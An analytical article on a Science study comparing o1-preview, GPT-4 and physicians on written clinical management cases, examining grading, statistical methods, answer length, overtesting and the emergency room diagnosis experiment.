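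A physician could in principle have improved on GPT-4's answer by keeping what was useful and adding what it had missed. If physicians and GPT-4 lost points independently of each other, combining a typical answer from each would earn about 62%. The realistic figure is lower, because some points are easy for everybody and the rubrics cap the points for each question. In the heart-rhythm case, for example, the published GPT-4 answer omits the patient's preferences and the cost of the monitor, and makes no decision on the blood thinner. A physician who kept the rest and added those three things would have gained 5 of the 23 points, or 22 percentage points.

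Wei Xing, an assistant professor at the University of Sheffield, commented on the *Science* article in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, a set of comments for journalists. To explain the medians of 41%, 42% and 34%, Xing suggested that doctors "may unconsciously defer to the AI’s answer" instead of thinking independently, and said this could become a bigger problem as AI becomes routine in clinics.

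The scores fit that suggestion, but also several others. Random assignment lets the trial show that access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores, but not how. Each physician answered a case only once, and nobody recorded what they would have written before consulting GPT-4. Two groups can also reach similar averages with quite different answers. For example, a physician might take two good ideas from GPT-4, reject a third that was also worth a point, and forget something while reading the output.

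Some of the trial's other results suggest that the physicians didn't simply copy GPT-4's answers. After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case than the control group, although copying would have been quick. Their scores also varied about as much as the control group's, whereas widespread copying would probably have made them more alike. However, Goh and colleagues noticed that physicians with GPT-4 more often expressed apparent empathy for patients and colleagues, and suspected that this came from the chatbot's training. They give no figures, but if they are right, some of GPT-4's manner carried over into the physicians' answers.

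*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) examined what physicians in this trial typed into GPT-4. The study had both chat records and scores for 158 cases from 42 of the 46 physicians. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted selected parts, some summarized it in their own words, and others typed short queries as they would into a search engine. Pasting the whole case and typing short queries were the most common approaches. For each of the five cases, between two and five physicians did not use the chatbot.

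Siden and colleagues had expected physicians who gave GPT-4 more of the case to score higher, since the GPT-4-alone answers came from a prompt containing all of it, but they found no such pattern. This result also fits poorly with the deference explanation, because a physician who pastes in the whole case gets back a complete set of answers to rely on, while one who asks a one-line question about a drug does not. The evidence is limited because physicians chose their own approach. Those who pasted in everything may have found the case hardest, and GPT-4's help could then have raised their scores to the level of the others.

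Siden and colleagues also interviewed 22 physicians who had worked through practice cases with GPT-4. These physicians generally found its management answers too broad and insensitive to the particular patient or hospital, and said they relied more on their own experience. One had tried writing summaries for GPT-4 to avoid "outsourcing all of my thinking". These accounts do not sound like deference, but Xing suggested that doctors defer unconsciously, and interviews are a poor way to detect influences that people don't notice.

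The same research group's earlier trial on diagnosis makes it seem less likely that physicians generally defer to GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports median scores of 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians who could use it and 74% for physicians who could not. The physicians with access would have scored far higher if they had simply adopted GPT-4's answers. The investigators suggested that physicians had prompted it poorly, or had stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test either idea. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, the contrast between the two trials could come from the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the model. Physicians also had less to gain from deferring in the management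 trial, because GPT-4 alone earned less than half the points.

A trial with a different design tested directly whether AI advice changes a doctor's mind. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw or requested advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answer. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. So physicians do act on GPT-4's advice, at least when the questions are multiple-choice and a researcher is watching. Some of the improvement may have come just from reconsidering the question, since the trial had no group that did so without AI.

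Even that experiment does not separate deference from good judgement, because a doctor who changes a wrong answer after good advice has done the right thing. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give some physicians plausible but wrong advice and see how many followed it. The management trial had no such condition. Comparing each physician's final answer with GPT-4's output in the chat records could still help. Siden and colleagues studied what physicians typed in, but not how much of the output they kept.

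The trial's investigators lean towards a mixture of causes. They suggest that using GPT-4 may have acted as a "time out" that made physicians think harder about the patient, and may also have given them ideas they would not have had. They propose separating these effects by adding a group that pauses to consider other factors without AI. This group would also help test Xing's suggestion, because deference would explain little of the improvement if a prompted pause raised scores as much as GPT-4 did.

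### Whom the 34% represents

The control group had 33 attending physicians and 13 residents. Thirty-two worked in internal medicine, 10 in emergency medicine and 4 in family medicine. All had answered an invitation from one of three academic networks and were paid a flat fee. Goh and colleagues do not report how many people ignored the invitation. Armitage describes the participants as coming from multiple regions and institutions across the United States, but the article does not break them down by workplace, so it is unclear how many practised outside large teaching hospitals.

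The article also doesn't give separate scores for residents and attending physicians, or for each specialty, which would help in interpreting the 34%. An emergency physician, for instance, seldom has to plan several weeks of tests for unexplained weight loss, so a low score on that case might be a poor measure of how well they handle emergencies. The physicians were also all generalists, whereas each rubric came from a panel with two subspecialists who had no one-hour limit. On a ward, a generalist who was unsure about a blood thinner after surgery could phone a cardiologist.

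The setting was less favorable than practice in some ways and more favorable in others. The physicians could not examine the patient, ask her questions or wait for a test result before planning the next step. Their only reason to write down every consideration was the instruction to put quality first, and they knew that no patient depended on the answer. But they had reference works, an organized summary of the facts and eleven uninterrupted minutes per decision, which is more than many hospital doctors get.

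The drawbacks of the setting don't undermine the comparison the trial was built to make, because they applied equally to both physician groups, whose conditions differed only in access to GPT-4. But the 34% is the median score of 46 paid volunteers in general specialties who typed answers to written cases within an hour, and it can't be used to estimate what a representative sample of American physicians would have scored.

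## How o1-preview was run, graded and compared with the earlier scores

### The run

For the management experiment, Brodeur and colleagues ran o1-preview with the trial's cases, prompt and rubrics, so only the model's answers and their grading were new. They had planned to reuse old data from the start, and in the abstract of their December 2024 preprint they described the primary outcome as a comparison with "identical prior experiments" that already had scores for physicians and older models.

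"Identical" is nearly accurate for the comparison with GPT-4, because both models received the same text in the same form. It is less accurate for the physicians, who had answered the cases section by section within an hour. If the prompt favoured either model, it probably favoured GPT-4, because Goh and colleagues had developed it for that model over several versions.

Li's critique, posted as allenlimd, gives run dates and settings for the study as a whole. It says the runs took place between September 2024 and August 2025, with "reasoning effort", which controls how long a model works on a problem, set to high. The output limit was 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than an answer to one case needs. OpenAI had shut off o1-preview in its API by the end of July 2025, so any runs in August probably used the full o1 model for the emergency room experiment.

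### Who graded the answers

The graders were two internists, Evelyn Bin Ling of Stanford and Priyank Jain of Cambridge Health Alliance, a health system near Boston. Peter Brodeur, one of the study's two lead authors, settled their disagreements. None of the three was an author of the trial or had graded its answers.

Ling and Jain reached a kappa of 0.71, slightly below the trial's 0.80. Kappa tends to be lower when scores are bunched together, and most of o1-preview's scores were high, so the lower figure does not mean that they were less careful. Two of the trial's graders had helped write the cases, so it is reassuring that people outside that team could apply the rubrics consistently.

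However, this kappa measures only how well Ling and Jain agreed with each other. If both were a little more generous than the trial's graders, their kappa could be just as high, but o1-preview's scores would be inflated. Brodeur and colleagues do not describe having Ling and Jain regrade any of the physicians' old answers, which would have helped check for this.

The trial's graders worked blind, but Brodeur and colleagues mention no blinding for the management experiment in the preprint's methods, and the main text of the *Science* article describes it only for the emergency room experiment. Ling and Jain apparently had only o1-preview's answers to grade, so hiding the source would have achieved little unless someone had added answers by physicians or GPT-4. They probably knew they were grading an AI model, which could have made them more lenient or stricter.

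Generous grading could account for part of o1-preview's lead, but hardly for most of it. On the 23-point heart-rhythm rubric, the lead over physicians with conventional resources would be about 11 points. To explain all of it, Ling and Jain would have had to award 11 points that the trial's graders would not have. Many of the rubric's lines leave little room for generosity, because graders check whether the answer mentions a specific item, such as a thyroid test. It is more plausible that they were too generous by 2 points, which would have raised o1-preview's score on that case by about 9 percentage points.

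### From 86% to 89%

o1-preview's median rose by 3 percentage points between the preprint and the published article. In the December 2024 preprint and a revised version from June 2025, Brodeur and colleagues had generated one answer to each case, five in total. For *Science* they generated three answers to each, making 15.

| | Preprint | *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview answers per case | 1 | 3 |
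| Total o1-preview answers | 5 | 15 |
| Median score | 86% | 89% |
| IQR | 82% to 87% | 79% to 91% |
| 95% interval for the adjusted lead over physicians with conventional resources, in percentage points | 31.7 to 66.3 | 38.3 to 58.5 |
| Middle of that interval | 49.0 | 48.4 |

The median rose from 86% to 89%, but o1-preview's adjusted lead, which is based on averages, fell very slightly. The higher median is therefore not evidence that the model did better in the later runs. The median of five scores is the third-highest, so it can shift by a few points with new answers.

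With the extra answers, the IQR of o1-preview's scores also widened, from 5 points in the preprint to 12 points in *Science*. By the usual method, the IQR of five scores runs from the second-lowest to the second-highest, which is a poor guide to how the model would do if someone asked it again. In the probability experiment, the same team generated 100 answers for each case. They probably generated far fewer here because physicians had to read and mark every management plan, whereas a computer can compare a number with a reference value.

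*Science* received the manuscript on 2 June 2025 and accepted it on 23 February 2026. If the submitted manuscript matched the June preprint, the team added the extra answers during peer review. Unless the team had saved some of those answers earlier, it would have had less than two months to generate them before OpenAI shut off o1-preview in the API.

The word "superhuman" disappeared from the title over the same period. The management result cannot have been the reason, because the median had risen and the average lead had barely changed.

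### How the statistical model works

Like the trial's team, Brodeur and colleagues compared the groups with a mixed-effects model, called "the regression" below to avoid confusion with the AI models. It splits each score into four parts:

*score = group + case + individual and trial number + remainder*

- **Group** is the average for o1-preview, GPT-4 alone, physicians with GPT-4 or physicians with conventional resources. It is a "fixed effect", meaning that the researchers wanted to estimate these four particular averages and the differences between them.
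- **Case** is an amount added to or subtracted from every score on a given case, depending on how easy or hard it is. This is a "random intercept". It is an intercept because it shifts all the scores by the same amount, and random because the calculation treats the five cases as draws from a larger pool of possible cases.
- **Individual and trial number** is another random intercept. The preprint defines trial number as the number of times a participant had answered a case. Each physician answered a case only once, so for physicians this part simply reflects how strong or weak a given physician is. For the AI models, the number distinguishes the first run from the second, third and so on.
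- **Remainder** is whatever the other parts do not explain, such as a physician happening to know a lot about one condition.

Suppose physicians with conventional resources score 36 on average. One of them, who usually scores 10 points above that average, takes a case on which scores are typically 8 points lower than average. The expected score is 36 + 10 − 8 = 38. If the physician scores 45, the remainder is 7.

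As the trial's team had done with GPT-4, they described each AI model as "a single individual".

The preprint gives two different numbers for the GPT-4 answers used in the calculation. In the methods, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that the earlier study had run GPT-4 three times, but their boxplot caption gives five answers per case. Goh and colleagues reported five for the trial, and that number also appears in *Science*. The "three" may have come from the experiment on landmark diagnostic cases, where the earlier researchers did run GPT-4 three times and the *Science* team used the same statistical method.

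### The estimated differences

Brodeur and colleagues report these adjusted differences in *Science*. The last column adds each difference to the comparison group's raw mean in the trial to give a rough estimate of o1-preview's mean score.

| o1-preview compared with | Difference between medians | Adjusted difference (95% interval) | Implied o1-preview mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 47 points | 41.0 (28.7 to 53.4) | 43.7 + 41.0 = 84.7% |
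| Physicians with GPT-4 | 48 points | 41.9 (31.8 to 52.0) | 43.0 + 41.9 = 84.9% |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 55 points | 48.4 (38.3 to 58.5) | 35.7 + 48.4 = 84.1% |

All three differences have a P value below 0.001. A difference this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand studies if o1-preview and the comparison group had the same average and the regression described the data fairly.

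The best-known comparison, 89% against 34%, is a 55-point difference between medians. The regression compares means instead, and estimates the difference at 48.4 points.

o1-preview's mean must be about 84% or 85%, which is 4 or 5 points below its median. A few of its answers scored well below the rest and pulled the mean down. The physicians' scores lean the other way, with a mean of 35.7% and a median of 34.4%. The two means are therefore closer together than the two medians. Starting from the unrounded difference of 54.6 points, o1-preview's weaker answers take off 4.9 and the physicians' stronger ones take off 1.3, leaving 48.4.

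The three implied means do not match exactly, probably because the physicians left some cases unfinished. Skipping mostly hard cases raises a group's raw mean and skipping mostly easy ones lowers it, and the regression adjusts for this. Both AI models answered every case, so the figure based on GPT-4, 84.7%, is probably the closest to o1-preview's actual mean.

The estimates also give the same difference as the trial's own analysis, in which Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than physicians without it. This is a useful check on the calculation but adds no new evidence about the physicians, because both analyses use the same scores.

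For most purposes, 48.4 is the better figure to quote for the gap because it uses every score, accounts for differences between cases and comes with an interval. The medians are easier to understand, and o1-preview's lead is very large by either measure.

### Why the interval became narrower

The interval for o1-preview's lead over physicians with conventional resources extended 17.3 points on either side of the estimate in the preprint and 10.1 points in *Science*. The number of physicians did not change, so the interval narrowed because of the ten additional o1-preview answers.

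The regression seems to have counted the three runs as three separate test-takers. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent results, so tripling them should make an interval narrower by a factor of about 1.73. The actual factor was 1.71.

The regression treats run 1 and run 2 of o1-preview as separately as it treats two physicians, which seems to conflict with the description of o1-preview as a single individual. The separation comes from the third part of the regression, which the team defined so that each combination of individual and trial number gets its own intercept. The preprint describes no further intercept shared by all the runs of one AI model.

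The interval for the comparison with GPT-4 supports this reading. It extends about 12.4 points either way, 1.2 times as far as the interval for the physicians, which is what the calculation should give if o1-preview counts as three test-takers and GPT-4 as five. With only three GPT-4 runs, the ratio would have been nearly 1.4, so the "three" in the preprint's methods was probably a mistake in the text, not an error in the published analysis.

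Counting each run as a separate test-taker makes the results look more certain than they would if o1-preview counted as one. If the model overlooks something in one run, such as what a drug costs, it will probably overlook it in the second and third runs too.

The interval of 38.3 to 58.5 may also be too wide because the regression, as described, uses the same two estimates for physicians and o1-preview, one of how much test-takers differ and one of the remaining variation. Nearly all the scores behind those estimates are the physicians', which vary much more than o1-preview's. The middle half of the physicians' scores covers 25 points, against 12 for o1-preview. The interval therefore partly reflects how much physicians differ from each other, and estimating o1-preview's smaller spread separately might narrow it.

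Even so, there was clearly a gap on these five cases. In the preprint, which had only one answer per case, the lower end of the interval for the gap was still 31.7 points.

### The comparison with GPT-4

The comparison between the two AI models is easier to interpret than the one with physicians, because neither model could get tired or lose interest, neither had to type its answer within an hour, and both received the whole case at once. The two models' tests differed mainly in who graded the answers and whether the graders knew which kind of answer they were reading.

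o1-preview scored 41.0 points higher than GPT-4, or between 9 and 10 points on the heart-rhythm rubric. By the same estimates, GPT-4 scored only 7.4 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. About 85% of o1-preview's lead over those physicians is therefore also a lead over GPT-4.

Like o1-preview, GPT-4 saw the whole case in advance and could not lose patience, but its median score was only 42%. Any unfair advantage this gave the models over the physicians could explain most of the gap only if o1-preview benefited from it much more than GPT-4 did. It might have done so by writing longer answers, which the rubrics tend to reward.

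The result does not show why o1-preview did better. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, which may well have helped it consider more aspects of a case. But the models could also differ in their medical knowledge, how closely they follow instructions and how many options they tend to list. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would need to compare versions of a model that differ only in their reasoning training, or vary how long one model works on each case.

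The trial's team scored the physicians separately on management decisions, diagnostic decisions and factual recall, but Brodeur and colleagues report only total scores for o1-preview in the article, so it is unclear whether the model gained most of its advantage on the management questions or on the easier factual ones. Every case included management questions, and they carried most of the points, so it would be hard for the model to reach a mean near 85% without doing well on them.

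The study also had no group of physicians working with o1-preview. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original experiments tested people using a computer, while theirs tested only the AI model. In the trial, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, but physicians with o1-preview would not necessarily score 89%. They might recognize its answers as better than their own and adopt most of them. They might also ignore much of a long answer, or use the model only for quick factual questions, as some physicians in the trial did with GPT-4.

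### What an interval based on five cases leaves out

The regression has no term for an advantage that varies from case to case, so the interval of 38.3 to 58.5 does not show that o1-preview would beat similar physicians by about that much on any set of management cases.

The random intercept for case allows a case to be harder or easier, but only by the same amount for everyone. Suppose o1-preview led the physicians by 70 points on unexplained weight loss and by 25 on the heart-rhythm case. The intercept could not represent that difference, so the regression would include it in the residual with chance variation between answers and treat it as averaging out as more answers are collected. But more runs on the same five cases could not show whether o1-preview's lead on a sixth would be closer to 70 points or to 25, so new cases would be needed.

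The lead is likely to vary, because a long list helps far more on the opening question about weight loss than on the one about the heart-rhythm case.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose o1-preview's average lead is 48 points and varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20, so that the lead would be between 28 and 68 points in about two thirds of cases. With only five cases, a standard 95% interval for the average lead over all such cases would run from about 24 to 73 points, even if every score were perfectly accurate. That is nearly two and a half times as wide as the published interval.

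The lower end of the interval would still be well above zero. The interval would reach zero only if the standard deviation were about 39 points. That seems unlikely, because the physicians' scores had a standard deviation of only 15.5, even with differences between people and cases combined, and most of o1-preview's scores were close together. The data therefore strongly support the claim that o1-preview earns more points than these physicians on cases and rubrics of this kind, but only weakly support any precise figure for the difference.

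Even the wider interval would apply only to cases like these five, which the trial's team did not draw at random from the decisions doctors make. A random sample of clinic visits would include many routine decisions, on which physicians might score much higher, and some that depend on examining the patient. The article gives only the combined results, so readers can't tell whether o1-preview's lead was similar on all five cases or came mainly from one or two with long rubrics.

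## What the paper's other experiments add about choosing tests and next steps

### Choosing the next test in 136 hospital cases

The study's other direct test of next steps uses the clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes from Massachusetts General Hospital. At these conferences, an expert receives the first part of a difficult case and explains what the patient might have. The published article then reports which tests the hospital's doctors chose and the final diagnosis. So graders could compare o1-preview's plan with what doctors did for a real patient, which they could not do with the Grey Matters cases.

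Brodeur and colleagues started with 143 cases published between 2021 and September 2024 and left out seven with no next test to choose. They had o1-preview list the possible diagnoses for each case, then asked in the same conversation which diagnostic tests it would order next. They set no limit on the number of tests. Two physicians scored each plan from 0 to 2. The case counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

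| Score | Meaning | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, "exactly right" | Nearly identical to the hospital's own tests | 119 | 87.5% |
| 1, "helpful" | Different, but useful or able to reach the diagnosis by another route | 15 | 11% |
| 0, "unhelpful" | No use in reaching the diagnosis | 2 | 1.5% |

No physicians did this task. The study compared o1-preview with physicians and GPT-4 on these conference cases only for diagnosis. The 87.5% is a high score, but nobody knows what a hospital doctor would have scored on the same scale.

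Some of the test choices may have been fairly easy once the right disease was on the list of possible diagnoses. In one case, the hospital's doctors suspected that a tumour was producing FGF23, a hormone that makes the kidneys lose phosphate. They measured phosphate loss, then FGF23, and looked for the tumour with a specialized PET scan. o1-preview proposed all three steps and scored 2. A specialist with the same suspicion would probably have ordered similar tests.

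o1-preview may also have come across many of the published cases during pretraining, which ended in October 2023. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this in the diagnosis task and found the correct diagnosis on its list in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. A difference of that size could easily be chance, but only 34 cases fell after the cutoff, and they report no such check for the choice of tests.

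### Why kappa was low despite 87% agreement

Brodeur and colleagues report that the two graders agreed on 113 of 130 plans (87%), but that kappa was only 0.26. They attribute the low kappa to "severe class imbalance", meaning that nearly all the plans received the same score.

The formula for kappa shows how this lowers the result:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

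If two graders mark the same 100 plans as "top" or "lower" and disagree on 13, their kappa depends heavily on how the other 87 split between the two ratings.

| | Nearly all top marks | Evenly divided marks |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the top mark | 84 | 44 |
| Both give a lower mark | 3 | 43 |
| They disagree | 13 | 13 |
| Observed agreement | 87% | 87% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 83% | 50% |
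| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.74 |

In the first column, each grader gives the top mark to about 90 plans, so chance agreement is 83% and even careful graders have little room to exceed it. Brodeur and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalizes a two-point disagreement more than a one-point disagreement, but imbalance affects it similarly.

The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' left eyes, with a kappa of 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the two ratings were about equally common, the same 53 agreements gave a kappa of 0.77.

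Most of o1-preview's plans could therefore be good matches despite the low kappa. The low kappa gives more reason to doubt the lower scores than the high ones. In the first column of the example, each grader gives a lower mark to nine or ten plans, but only three plans get a lower mark from both. If the real graders were similar, they often disagreed about which plans fell short. They settled their differences by discussion, so the 11% and 1.5% depend heavily on how those discussions went.

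### A plan with more than 30 tests

One of the plans that scored 1 was for a patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. The hospital's first test was CT enterography, a scan for which the patient drinks a large volume of contrast fluid. It showed at least 20 cm of inflamed small bowel. The preprint prints o1-preview's plan, shortened by a physician to leave out the explanations:

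- **Bowel:** colonoscopy with biopsies, an upper endoscopy, MR enterography (a similar scan using magnetic resonance) and stool markers of inflammation.
- **Infection:** four kinds of stool test, plus tests for *Yersinia*, *Campylobacter*, leptospirosis, Lyme disease and two other tick-borne infections.
- **Autoimmune disease:** antibodies linked to lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, complement proteins and the HLA-B27 marker.
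- **General laboratory tests:** blood counts, inflammation, body chemistry, iron, vitamin B12, pancreatic enzymes and urine.
- **Imaging:** an abdominal ultrasound, a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis, and X-rays or MRI of the joints.
- **Other tests:** a blood smear, a bone marrow biopsy "if indicated", and complement proteins a second time.
- **Consultations:** gastroenterology, infectious disease, rheumatology and allergy.

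Li, writing as allenlimd, rightly objects that the graders could not mark the plan down for adding inappropriate items to reasonable ones. o1-preview seems to have lost a point for naming a reasonable alternative to the hospital's test, but none for the many tests the patient probably did not need. Its plan includes MR enterography and an ordinary CT scan, but not the CT enterography the hospital used. The published case says that doctors can use either form of enterography, although CT is a suitable first choice.

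Those extra tests could give a patient false alarms. As a rough illustration, if 20 unnecessary tests each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Someone would then have to interpret the abnormal result. In the study's probability experiment, o1-preview was not consistently good at this. After a positive test in a urinary infection case, it put the chance of disease at a median of 90%, although the top of the reference range was 8.3%. Clinicians were nearly as far off, at 80%. On a heart case, however, its median of 10.9% was within the reference range of 2% to 11%, while the clinicians' median was 70%.

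A long list of tests did not guarantee a good score. In another case, a woman had encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function, and the test that mattered was her blood ammonia level. o1-preview proposed 20 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy and screening for heavy metals, and sorted many of them into first, second and third line. It left out ammonia, and the plan scored 0.

Many of the same researchers later built a larger set of tasks from these conferences, called CPC-Bench. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) explain that a language model does the scoring and gives a testing plan the full 2 points if it matches the one the hospital followed or is "a superset of" it. A plan that adds 30 unnecessary tests to the right one can therefore still earn full marks. An earlier version of the paper, *Advancing Medical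 Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, reports that OpenAI's o3 chose an appropriate next test in 98% of 377 cases, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in 94% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%. It gives no physician scores for this task. Because the models score so close to the maximum, the task can now do little to distinguish good test selection from excellent, and it wasn't designed to detect excessive testing.

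### The six landmark diagnostic cases

The landmark cases do have a physician comparison, and they limit how many next steps a participant can propose. They come from a 1994 study of diagnostic computer programs and describe real patients. Researchers have never released them publicly, so they are unlikely to be in o1-preview's training data.

The physician and GPT-4 scores come from the earlier trial on diagnosis, which Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran in November and December 2023 and reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. For each case, participants named three possible diagnoses, gave findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Graders awarded each next step 0 to 2 points for correctness. Only three steps counted, so listing more tests could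 not raise a participant's score.

Brodeur and colleagues ran o1-preview once on each of the same cases and compared the scores using the same kind of regression as in the management experiment.

| Group | Median score (IQR) | o1-preview's adjusted lead, in percentage points (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97% (95% to 100%) | | |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% (82% to 97%) | 4.4 (−19.0 to 27.7) | 0.7 |
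| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% (66% to 87%) | 18.6 (−2.0 to 39.3) | 0.076 |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% (63% to 84%) | 20.2 (−0.4 to 40.9) | 0.055 |

None of o1-preview's leads was statistically significant, because every interval includes zero. Even a 20-point lead is uncertain when o1-preview's estimate depends on only six answers. When planning their trial, Goh and colleagues assumed that scores on a single case would have a standard deviation of about 16 points. An average of six such scores has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, even before accounting for differences in overall ability between test-takers. With only one set of answers from o1-preview, the regression cannot show how much of its score reflects an unusually good run.

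The published interval implies a standard error of 10 to 11 points. A lead usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and the 20.2-point lead falls just short. More physicians would have narrowed the interval only slightly, because the average for those with conventional resources already came from 119 completed cases. More answers from o1-preview would have narrowed it much more. If the model had answered each case three times with the same average score, and the regression had counted each answer separately, as it apparently did in the management experiment, the interval would have run from roughly 8 to 32 points.

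In the original trial, GPT-4 led the physicians with conventional resources by only 16 points, but Goh and colleagues had run it three times on each case. The interval for that lead was 2 to 30 points (P = 0.03), so it was significant, while o1-preview's larger lead was not. This difference in significance does not mean that GPT-4 beat the physicians and o1-preview only matched them.

Brodeur and colleagues write that o1-preview "performed comparably" to all three groups. Readers could easily mistake that for evidence that o1-preview and the physicians performed equally well. The interval for that comparison is compatible with no lead for o1-preview and with a lead of 40 points, and the best estimate is about halfway between. GPT-4's median was already 92%, which left o1-preview little room to do better. The regression ignores the 100% maximum, so the upper end of the interval for the GPT-4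 comparison, a lead of 27.7 points, is not realistic.

This result is limited evidence about choosing next steps, which account for only about a quarter of the points under the published scoring rules. Most of the other points are for the diagnosis and the evidence for it. A median of 97% means that o1-preview lost very few points on at least half the cases, so the graders must have found its next steps on those cases largely acceptable. But there is no separate published score for next steps for either o1-preview or the physicians, and the physicians could have lost most of their points elsewhere.

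### Diagnosis in the emergency room

The emergency room experiment used real patients, but it tested only diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected patients who had come to Beth Israel Deaconess and included 76 in the final analysis. The full o1 model, GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each gave up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. They worked from what the electronic record contained at each point: a nurse's first assessment at triage, then the emergency physician's evaluation, then the notes on admission to a ward or intensive care.

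Two other attending physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing who or what had produced them. To hide the source, the researchers reduced every answer to a plain ranked list and spelled out abbreviations. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or an AI model, one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
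|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages are the share of patients whose list included the exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, in any of its five places, although allenlimd describes the triage figure as the share that o1 ranked first. At triage, o1 was right for nine more patients than the better-scoring physician. By admission the difference was two patients, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the two earlier points. Peter Brodeur described this to the health technology outlet DHI as "converging performance" as more information becomes available (DHI's *AI vs. physicians*, 2026).

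A better list of diagnoses at triage could help a doctor choose tests sooner, but the experiment did not examine what anyone would have done with it. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often depend on triage, disposition (where the patient goes next, such as home, a ward or intensive care) and immediate management rather than on diagnostic accuracy. For example, doctors may have to give fluids and antibiotics to a patient with a fever and dangerously low blood pressure before they know where the infection is. The researchers also selected only patients whom the hospital went on to admit, so they could not have tested whether o1 can tell who is safe to send home, even with different questions.

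## Objections to the 89% versus 34% comparison, and how far they hold

In May 2026 Allen Li criticized the management result in an eLetter, an online comment attached to the *Science* article. Li accepts that the study documents real progress and thinks the emergency room experiment is its strongest part, but objects to people citing 89% versus 34% as proof that AI reasons better than physicians. Li's main complaints are that the scoring favours long answers and that the physicians' scores come from older studies. Other possible weaknesses are the small number of cases and the chance that the material was in o1-preview's training data.

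### Long answers and a rubric without penalties

The rubrics add points for listed items and subtract none for wrong ones. According to Li, an AI model that lists everything will therefore collect most of the points, while a physician who gives a focused answer will cover fewer items, even with sharper reasoning. Li writes that o1-preview's answers were much longer than the physicians' but gives no lengths.

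Many of the same researchers had raised this concern about the earlier trial. In its preprint, Goh and colleagues noted that language models often write much longer answers than people, and that length alone might explain why physicians with GPT-4 scored higher. The limitations section of the *Science* article has no such caveat about o1-preview, and Brodeur and colleagues do not report the length of the management answers in the main text.

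The heart-rhythm rubric suggests that the problem is coverage more than length. A bare list of keywords that earns all 23 points fits into about 250 characters:

- **Question 1:** preventive enoxaparin, thyroid test, echocardiogram, electrolytes.
- **Question 2:** yes; her preference, stroke-risk score, bleeding-risk score, length and number of episodes.
- **Question 3:** apixaban.
- **Question 4:** yes; Holter; cost, duration of monitoring; use the results for anticoagulation, rate control and rhythm control.

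That is less than half the length of the physician's answer that scored 8. A focused answer can cover every item on this case if the writer knows which considerations the panel had in mind. A longer answer helps because it has more chances to include them. Li's claim is more convincing for the weight-loss question, which is worth 19 points, because a few well-chosen tests could not earn most of them.

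The lack of penalties for inappropriate items is a separate problem. On the heart-rhythm rubric, the medians are 12 or 13 points apart. If graders had deducted a point for each inappropriate item, o1-preview would have needed 12 or 13 more of them than a typical physician to lose its lead. That seems unlikely on a case with such specific questions, but more plausible on the weight-loss case, given that o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests for the patient with Crohn's disease. Peter Brodeur told TechTarget that a model might get the diagnosis right but "also suggest unnecessary testing" that could expose a patient to harm.

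### What the trial's data show about length

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* provides some evidence on how much answer length matters. In a supplementary analysis of the trial, scores rose by about 0.3 percentage points for every 100 extra characters in a physician's answers (95% interval 0.2 to 0.4). Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7).

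Longer answers account for roughly two fifths of GPT-4's benefit to physicians, or 2.8 points, at least statistically. At the estimated rate of points per character, this implies that physicians with GPT-4 wrote about 900 more characters per case than those without it.

At the same rate, length would explain little of o1-preview's lead. To gain 48.4 points, its answers would have to be about 16,000 characters longer than the physicians', or some 2,500 words. The interval for the rate puts the figure anywhere between 12,000 and 24,000 characters. For comparison, these are the approximate lengths of the three complete answers that Goh and colleagues published for the heart-rhythm case:

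| Answer | Length in characters | Score out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring physician | 2,900 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 2,200 | About 15 (reconstructed from the rubric) |
| Lower-scoring physician | 550 | 8 |

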